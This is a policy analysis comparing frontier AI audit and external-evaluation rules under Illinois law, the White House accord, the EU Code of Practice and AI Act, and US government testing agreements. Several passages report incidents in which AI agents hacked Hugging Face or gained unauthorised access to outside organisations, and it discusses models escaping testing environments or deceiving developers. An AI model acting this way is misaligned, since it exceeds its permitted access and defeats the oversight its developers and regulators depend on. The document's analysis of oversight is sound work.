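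The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. For example, a developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029 and have to retain an auditor from about the beginning of April.

Registration starts before the audits. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and paying a share of the cost of administering the law. The agency must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public should know well before the first audit which companies will need one. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day.

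### What the auditor must examine

Under section 10(d), the auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10 alone. That section requires a large developer to:

- publish a safety framework covering ten topics, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model;
- send the Agency summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months;
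- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An Illinois audit therefore has little bearing on harms such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

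The Illinois Act's audit covers compliance with section 10, but not the duty to report safety incidents to the state (section 15) or the whistleblower protections (section 20). An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company that reported an incident late, unless the company's own framework had promised prompt reports. Some summaries describe a wider audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to the developer's compliance with the Act's obligations, and Cooley, another law firm, refers to compliance with the Act as a whole.

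The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the measures the developer will take in response, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights. An auditor can therefore report a missing topic or a broken promise, but cannot fail a developer for a weak threshold, because the Act contains no general duty of reasonable care like the one SB 1047's auditors would have applied.

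Cooley expects AI audits to involve verifying how well companies' safeguards work. Whether an Illinois audit does so will depend largely on what each company has promised. If a company's framework commits it to blocking a stated share of dangerous requests, an auditor can measure whether it does. But if the framework only commits the company to "considering appropriate safeguards", minutes of a meeting where it discussed them can be enough to show compliance.

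The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor another way to examine a company's safety claims themselves. Suppose a company states in its transparency report that a model offers no meaningful help with biological weapons, but its own experts wrote the opposite in their notes. An auditor who reads those notes has found a possible breach of section 10, regardless of what the company promised in its framework. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so the auditor would have to consider whether the company had grounds for its claim.

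The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses internally, including models that get around its oversight. Illinois, like California, generally counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A hack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face might not have to be reported, but an auditor would still have to check whether the company had followed its own rules on internal use.

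After the audit, the auditor must write a report containing:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry them out;
4. the names of the people involved in the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
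6. the methods and the kinds of information reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

SB 1047 had no equivalent of the fourth, fifth and sixth items, which should help readers judge the auditor as well as the company. But the terms "substantially" and "material" leave the auditor a lot of discretion. One auditor might report a skipped test as a material deviation, while another might not because the company ran a similar test a month later. DLA Piper also points out that the Act does not define "internal controls".

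### Rules on money, competence and access

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, so an audit firm could not own shares in its client. The developer also may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the results, which would rule out a bonus for a clean report. An audit firm may still hope that the developer will hire it again the next year.

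The Act does not mention consulting work, require companies to change auditors after some years, or bar an auditor from taking a job with the client. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helped design the controls it later reviews. Illinois's requirement that the audit be "independent" would probably rule out such a firm. If it did not, the firm's report would still have to disclose the conflict.

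An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm can therefore bring in specialists instead of training its own. No state office accredits auditors or approves a company's choice. The auditor must follow best practices and "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase used in financial audits. There is no standard frontier AI audit, so the first firms will have to work out many of the methods themselves.

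The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. For security, the company may restrict note-taking and copying, demand confidentiality, and require the auditor to read documents on company premises.

Such rules make sense for records of a model's advice on pathogens, but they could also weaken the audit. An auditor who reads a test log in a locked room may have to defend a finding that the company disputes months later, with few notes and no copy of the log.

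The Act does not expressly give auditors access to the model. An auditor that wanted to run its own tests would have to argue that the model was among the "materials" it needed, which would be hard where company records are enough to show whether the company kept a promise.

### Can any state agency see the full report?

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send a copy to the Agency and the Attorney General, and law firms differ on whether that copy may be redacted. Cooley writes that the public gets a redacted version and that the two offices get "the audit report", which suggests the full text. DLA Piper finds no provision giving any state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

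The text of the Act supports DLA Piper's reading. Section 10(d)(4)(A) requires the developer to send both offices "a copy of the redacted report". Section 10(d)(4)(B) lets the offices request access to the report, but only "with redactions".

Section 15(f)(3) exempts from the state's public records law any unredacted audit report "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General", but it gives neither of them the power to obtain one. A company might hand a report over voluntarily. The Attorney General might also be able to get one through the courts during a lawsuit, which would give some purpose to the developer's duty to keep an unredacted copy for as long as it offers the model plus five years.

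The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. But officials cannot read the redacted text to check whether a company has hidden an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret. SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General do so.

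### Penalties under the Illinois law

A company that skips its audit risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same caps apply if it breaks its own framework, makes a banned statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident. Only the Attorney General can sue. These penalties are trivial for Google, and even for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, they are at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a first violation and 0.6 percent for each later one.

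A bad audit result carries no penalty of its own and does not stop the company from releasing or selling a model. But if the published report describes a material departure from the company's framework, it provides evidence of a violation, and the Attorney General has grounds to sue. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become roadmaps for regulators. This risk gives companies a reason to fix problems early, but also to write a vague framework and hire a lenient auditor.

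Auditors face no penalties under the Illinois Act, because its civil penalties for audit failures apply only to large frontier developers. SB 1047 would have penalised auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. An Illinois auditor who did so would risk damage to its reputation and liability under other laws.

The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer must retain an auditor every year, but the 30-day publication period starts only when the report arrives. Because the duties to have a framework and to retain an auditor both begin in January 2028, the first public reports may not appear until late that year or in 2029.

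### California's two laws on auditors

SB 813 allows California to designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private assessors of AI. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

California is therefore building a supply of recognised auditors without requiring anyone to use them. Illinois requires audits but does not recognise particular auditors, so a developer can hire a firm that no state has vetted. It could also hire a firm that California has designated or registered, as long as the firm met the Illinois rules on competence and financial interests. That firm would have something to lose if California could remove its status for poor work.

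Virginia is at an earlier stage. According to DLA Piper, the state's new law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether a system of IVOs would be feasible and what effects it would have.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The six companies include Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX, but not Microsoft or Amazon. The accord is separate from the voluntary government reviews of advanced models that Trump ordered in June, which Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* describes.

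*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company first establishes internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems. An internal team then checks that the controls are operating. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

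This order of work is sensible and resembles how large companies organise financial controls. It also gives the results to directors who can overrule the staff responsible for a launch. However, the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments. The external auditor would have to examine the companies' models, roughly the task that Trump told reporters at the same event was "very hard" for anyone coming in from outside because the models are so complex.

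The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged in the accord that lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into laws or regulations. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start.

The original accord gave no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and agreed to several. As Stan reports, each company will do the following by 31 December 2026:

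- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

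The auditor is therefore in place a month before the standards are. A firm hired in December could use that month to tell the company whether its draft standards are clear enough to audit. But if the firm helps write them, it will later be reviewing its own work, which is the conflict Desai describes.

### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a team to examine its safety controls for six months, while the other might commission a narrow review of one product, omit its most serious risks and receive a favourable report. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another commercial auditor, also calls for rules,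 arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less.

Both commentators work for firms that could profit from stricter qualifications. Desai's company, Schellman, for example, sells accredited AI assurance. Their main point still holds, because a buyer who wants only a certificate has little reason to pay for a thorough examination.

Descriptions of the outsider's job also vary. Under the accord, the outsider assesses whether a company's controls work, which a firm could do by reviewing records once a year. In the December statement, the company hires an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous work with access to the models. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, since a model tester and an accounting firm would probably examine very different things.

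None of the four layers gives the auditor a right to see particular evidence or requires anyone to publish the findings. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, agree on its scope over the following year and still meet its only audit deadline. The pact also named no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), published the day after the signing.

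| | Illinois Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX |
| Start | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after qualifying | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with section 10, including the company's own framework | Whether internal controls work |
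| Who may audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company | Not defined |
| Access | All reasonably necessary materials, under the company's security rules | No stated right |
| Who receives the report | The public and the state, both with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Date for finishing the audit | None | None |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

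On paper, the accord's test of whether a company's controls work is more probing than a test of whether the company follows its own framework. A company can follow its framework exactly while its controls fail to catch a dangerous model, and an auditor checking whether the controls work should notice. But without an agreed standard, the company and its auditor can decide for themselves what counts as "working".

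California's SB 53 could make the promise partly enforceable, but only against a company that writes its outside audit into its published safety framework.

### Proposals in Congress

The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to DLA Piper, it would require large frontier developers to hire IVOs, which the federal government would license and oversee. This would fill the largest gap in the Illinois law, because an auditor that wrote careless or dishonest reports could lose its licence. Developers would still hire their own auditors, so the licensing authority would have to guard against evaluator shopping.

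The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would also rely on private verifiers competing for business. Competition may produce better tests, but it can also reward verifiers for being quick and agreeable. How well the system works would depend largely on whether a public body can discipline bad verifiers.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework had already included third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint lists obligations that have to be met in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. A law can order audits immediately, for example, but they will mean little until auditors have a standard and enough evidence to apply it to. The same objection applies to the White House accord, which sets a December deadline for hiring auditors but a January deadline for the standards.

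Any federal bill also faces political resistance. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress and the lack of consensus had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

Section 17 of the Illinois Act lets the Agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow instead of the state's rules. To qualify, the federal rules must require third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Those audits must also cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit clause omits. The White House accord would not qualify in its present form because it sets no standards for reporting incidents.

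### One company under the accord and the Illinois law

Suppose one of the accord's signatories also meets the Illinois thresholds. Its framework promises six tests of a new model's virology knowledge before release. In spring 2028 its staff run four, skip the other two to meet a launch date, and release the model. An outside auditor later discovers the omission.

Under the accord, the auditor reports to the independent committee of the board, which should make sure that the company runs the skipped tests or changes its procedures. The public would already have seen the company's roadmap for safety controls, promised by the end of 2026, but would learn about the skipped tests only if the company disclosed them or somebody leaked the report.

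In Illinois, the company would by then have appeared on the Agency's public list and posted its framework online. Its transparency report would have summarised the company's risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part. A careful reader might notice that the summary covered four tests instead of six, though a short summary could easily hide the difference.

If the auditor delivers its report on 1 September 2028, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report by 1 October. If the auditor considers the omission material, it must describe the omission in the report, explain the company's reasons and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety had real power, which may show whether anyone could have delayed the launch. The company could redact the pathogen names and test questions to protect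 public safety, but would have to explain why as far as it safely could.

The Attorney General could then seek up to $1 million for the broken promise, but the model could stay on sale in the meantime. If the auditor decided that two missing tests were not a material deviation, the report might not mention them, and it would not have to address whether six tests would have been enough.

The company could hire the same firm for both audits and have it write a single report. Its directors could then read the full report, while the Attorney General would receive a redacted copy.

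## When does the EU Code of Practice require external evaluators?

A company that has signed the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice must have external evaluators test a model before releasing it in the EU, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators do not check whether the company follows its own rules, which auditors in Illinois will do from 2028. The Code has no equivalent of the yearly audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for large online platforms, or of the notified bodies that certify medical devices.

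### A voluntary Code and a binding Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties in Article 55(1): evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties apply to all such providers on the EU market, including those that haven't signed the Code.

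The Act leaves open who should do the testing. Recital 114, quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models*, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A company could therefore argue that the Act lets it run every test itself.

The Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is more specific than the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods.

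CSET describes this benefit as a "presumption of conformity", but the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, could find that a signatory followed every clause and still broke the law. Conversely, a signatory that skips an external evaluation does not automatically owe a fine, because fines are for breaches of the Act. It would have to persuade the AI Office that its own testing was enough.

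### The default duty in Appendix 3.5

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to the company's own staff. The duty applies separately to each systemic risk. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must add any others they identify. Evaluating biological risks requires different expertise from evaluating manipulation, so one model may need several evaluators.

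The evaluations are part of a full risk assessment, which the company must finish before putting the model on the market. The company must repeat the assessment if something substantially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or a large gain in capability. With some exceptions, it must also update the assessment for its most capable models at least every six months, though it need not redo work that is still valid. External evaluators may therefore have to return after a major upgrade.

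To qualify, an evaluator must:

1. have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in testing models;
2. have suitable information security protocols;
3. agree to protect the company's confidential information, if the work requires access to it.

The Code's glossary requires an independent evaluator to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company or its affiliates and to be free of the company's control in reaching conclusions. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect this freedom. But the company chooses the evaluator and presumably pays it, and the Code does not specify how large a fee creates dependence. An accounting firm with thousands of clients would probably qualify as independent, while a small non-profit that earned half its income from one developer probably should not.

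The company must give evaluators adequate access, information, computing power and time. Access can include, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, while California's SB 53 sets no minimum. The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, because its staff could otherwise learn the test questions and train the next model to do well on them.

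The evaluators cannot stop a release. The company decides whether the risks are acceptable, and must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' work influenced that decision. The evaluators' reports go to the Office with the company's own Model Report, as far as existing confidentiality duties allow.

### The exemption for a "similarly safe" model

A company does not need an external evaluator for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions apply:

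- the company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference between the models, in their safeguards for example, could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

The company may disregard a minor gain in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.

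Suppose a company released model A after external evaluators had tested it, and now plans to release model B, a cheaper version. On the company's benchmarks, A scored 60 percent in virology and 70 in hacking, while B scores 55 and 76. The company can claim the exemption for biological weapons if nothing else about B increases that risk. It would struggle to claim one for cyberattacks, because a six-point increase is hardly negligible, so it should hire an evaluator with expertise in hacking. If B also had a weaker filter on questions about pathogens, the company could lose the biological exemption too, despite B's lower virology score.

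The reference model does not need to have passed an external test. A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 qualifies if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This option matters less each year because few new frontier models are as weak as those of mid-2025. A newer reference model must have gone through the company's full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the company's report on it.

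Exemptions can also build on one another. Once model B has completed its assessment, it can become the reference model for C, and C for D. Each could be slightly more capable than the last, and the Code does not require comparing D with A. It does require a safety margin for uncertainty in each comparison, which should limit the cumulative increase if companies apply it strictly.

If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another one or to complete the steps it skipped. The Code does not automatically require the company to withdraw the newer model in the meantime.

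### The exemption for a failed search

The second exemption applies when a company has tried to appoint qualified evaluators and failed. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Suppose a company needs someone to test a model's ability to manipulate voters. It opens a public call four months before the planned release and receives three applications. One applicant depends on the company for most of its income, another has no security protocols, and the third is a respected political psychologist who has never tested an AI model. None qualifies alone, although the company might be expected to ask whether the psychologist could join a team of experienced testers. If that fails,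 the company can release the model without an external test of manipulation, but it should require stronger evidence from its own tests than it otherwise would.

A company that opened the same call a month before release would have a weaker case, because 20 business days for the search and 20 for the tests add up to eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations. The Code does not specify whether a company has failed to appoint an evaluator "despite" an early search if it finds a qualified one but offers too little money or access for the evaluator to accept. If that counted, companies could excuse themselves by making offers that evaluators would refuse.

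The Code addresses the shortage of qualified auditors, which critics also raised in California, by excusing a company from external evaluation only when it cannot find an evaluator for a particular model and risk. This exemption ends once a competent evaluator applies.

### Who decides whether an exemption applies?

The company first decides whether it is exempt from using an external evaluator, and the AI Office does not have to approve an exemption before the model's release. If no external evaluator took part, the company must explain in its Model Report which exemption applies and why. If it used one, it must explain why it chose that evaluator. The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require.

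The AI Office might not see a company's justification for using no external evaluators until three weeks after the model goes on sale. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must cover whether external evaluators influenced the decision to release, but the justification for not using any can wait for the full report.

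The Office can reject the company's reasoning afterwards and use its legal powers under the Act. It will have some evidence, because the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. Outsiders will find the company's reasoning much harder to judge, because companies have to publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this limit for reducing public scrutiny. For a "similarly safe" model, companies don't have to publish a summary at all.

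### Evaluators after release and security reviewers

Measure 3.5 of the Code gives a wider group of researchers access to released models. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the models' written reasoning. The company selects the evaluators but must publish its criteria. "Similarly safe" models are exempt from this duty as well, so a company can avoid outside testing both before and after release if one comparison shows that its model qualifies.

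These researchers have more freedom to publish than a typical contractor. The company may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, if they follow rules such as not misusing user data or endangering the public. It can delay publishing a finding by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The researchers are closer than a paid auditor to what California's working group meant by a third party.

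The Code is much less strict about outside checks of security, such as protection against theft of a model's weights. Appendix 4.5 calls for regular independent reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate" and "as appropriate" to reduce systemic risks. The company judges whether its own experts are good enough, which is a poor arrangement because a weak security team may not know what it is missing. A signatory can also use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. If an outside firm carries out a review, the signatory gives the AI Office the report, if available, on the same terms as an external evaluator's report.

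### What changed between the first draft and the final text

Sub-Measure 17.1 of the Code's first draft, from late 2024, required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office and third-party evaluators as suitable testers. The Decoder pointed out that this went beyond the AI Act, and asked whether the Office had the expertise to test the most complex models.

| | First draft | Final text |
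|---|---|---|
| Testers | Independent experts, such as the AI Office and third-party evaluators | Independent external evaluators chosen by the company |
| Exemptions in the clause | None | A similarly safe model; a failed search |
| Review of the company's own evidence | Possible | Not part of Appendix 3.5 |
| Guidance | From the AI Office, where available | Qualifications, access and time set out in the Code |

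The final text made the duty easier to avoid but harder to satisfy with a token test. The first draft's word "sufficient" left almost everything undefined, while Appendix 3.5 and the nearby appendices specify what a tester needs. The loss of the evidence review is more serious. Under the first draft, an outsider might have reviewed the company's own results, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Under Appendix 3.5, a company can satisfy its duty by having outsiders run their own tests, without anyone outside the AI Office reading the rest of its case.

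The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). It had 16 safety and security commitments, which the drafters reduced to 10 in the final version. About 1,000 stakeholders, including companies, civil society groups and member states, took part in the process.

Nobody has publicly taken or been given credit for removing the AI Office from the clause. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs say they took feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, made "difficult trade-offs" and dealt with "challenging legal constraints". The law may explain part of the change. The Act accepts internal testing where appropriate, so an unconditional duty to use external evaluators would have been hard to present as a way of complying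 with it.

### The AI Office's own powers

The AI Office can still test models, but it now does so under the Act, when it chooses, and not as a step in every release. The Commission, acting through the Office, has four main powers over providers of general-purpose models:

- **Article 91:** demand documents and information;
- **Article 92:** evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it;
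- **Article 93:** order a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model;
- **Article 101:** impose fines.

All four became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The companies' duties had already applied for a year, but the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches until then (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). For models already on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

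Detailed rules for evaluations and fines followed on 10 August 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code and for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do. An evaluator hired under Appendix 3.5 gets the access that the company considers adequate, and the AI Office can later judge whether it was.

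The Commission also chooses its own experts. It can hold an open call, pick from a standing list, directly appoint members of its scientific panel, or use the EU's procurement rules. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as any contracts over at least the previous 12 months with the company under evaluation or any other provider. The company can object to an expert but has no veto.

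The people best qualified to test a frontier model for the Commission are often those who have tested one for a developer under Appendix 3.5. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them, but the Commission has to weigh it. If the Commission applies this rule strictly, it will have few experts to choose from, but if it is lenient, it may appoint people who hope to work for the developer again.

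In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health or safety, among other grounds, it can temporarily stop a company from making a model available. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a German report on the Commission's powers, notes that a structured dialogue normally comes before an order under Article 93. The company can offer commitments in that dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

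The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. These fines could be far larger than any under the Illinois law.

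The Office may lack the staff to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, support the Office. The European Commission announced Abate's appointment in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office has also sought outside contractors for technical work, including tests of AI agents.

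### Who has signed?

The European Commission lists 21 organisations as signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Many smaller signatories have no model with systemic risk, so they have no duty under Appendix 3.5. When the Code appeared, its chairs expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the systemic-risk rules.

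Meta refused to sign the Code, as CSET reported in July 2025, and was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026. Nvidia is not on the list either, although both companies joined the White House accord. Meta must still meet the AI Act's duties for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU. It could try to do so with internal tests alone, but CSET expects the Code to indicate how rigorous such alternatives should be.

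The Commission does not publish the names of the evaluators that signatories have used under Appendix 3.5. Signatories must explain their choices to the AI Office, but the Code does not require them to name the evaluators publicly. Some companies name outside testers when they release a model, but readers may not know whether a test met the Code's standards for independence, time and access, or covered every risk that required an external evaluator.

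### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to KIberblick, more than 30 providers received them, mainly those not already in informal contact with the Office. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

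OpenAI and Anthropic soon received requests too. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report of 14 October, links the requests to the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The Office may therefore be checking whether companies used the external evaluators the Code requires, although she did not mention Appendix 3.5.

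Enforcement is still at an early stage. In September a Commission spokesperson said that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, but the enforcement reported since then has consisted of questions. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. He urged the Office to use its powers more actively. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that by October the Commission faced wider criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

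The law changed little for frontier developers in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted on 8 July, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, until December 2027 or August 2028. It kept general-purpose model providers' duties in force and strengthened the AI Office's powers, according to a summary by Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova.

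It is disputed whether the Act covers the hacking incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act's rules apply to a model that escapes from a company's testing environment. The Code has a similar gap. Signatories must monitor risks throughout development, but the lighter tests they run during that time need not follow Appendix 3, and the full assessment with external evaluators is due only before the model goes on the market. A company could therefore run a dangerous unreleased model on its own computers for months before the Code required an outsider to test it.

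## On what terms do governments test models before release?

CAISI and UK AISI test frontier models before release only with the developer's agreement, whereas the European Commission can demand access to a model. In June 2026 it became less clear how freely an American developer could refuse. President Trump set up a voluntary review of new models on 2 June. Ten days later his Commerce Department issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

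### The US testing agreements

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Its known agreements date from its time as CAISI. Congress has not required developers to submit models to it.

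The institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release. They did not cover other frontier developers or provide for telling the public about the tests.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older agreements had also changed and now reflected updated memoranda of understanding (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Such memoranda usually record each side's intentions without legally binding either. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the new terms followed the Commerce Secretary's directives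 and the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not specify which terms had changed.

According to NIST's announcement, CAISI can evaluate models before their public release and continue afterwards. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but the announcement mentions no duty to do so. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

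Governments can run classified tests that private auditors would find hard to match. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, gave CNN the example of checking whether a model knows classified information and might leak it (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*).

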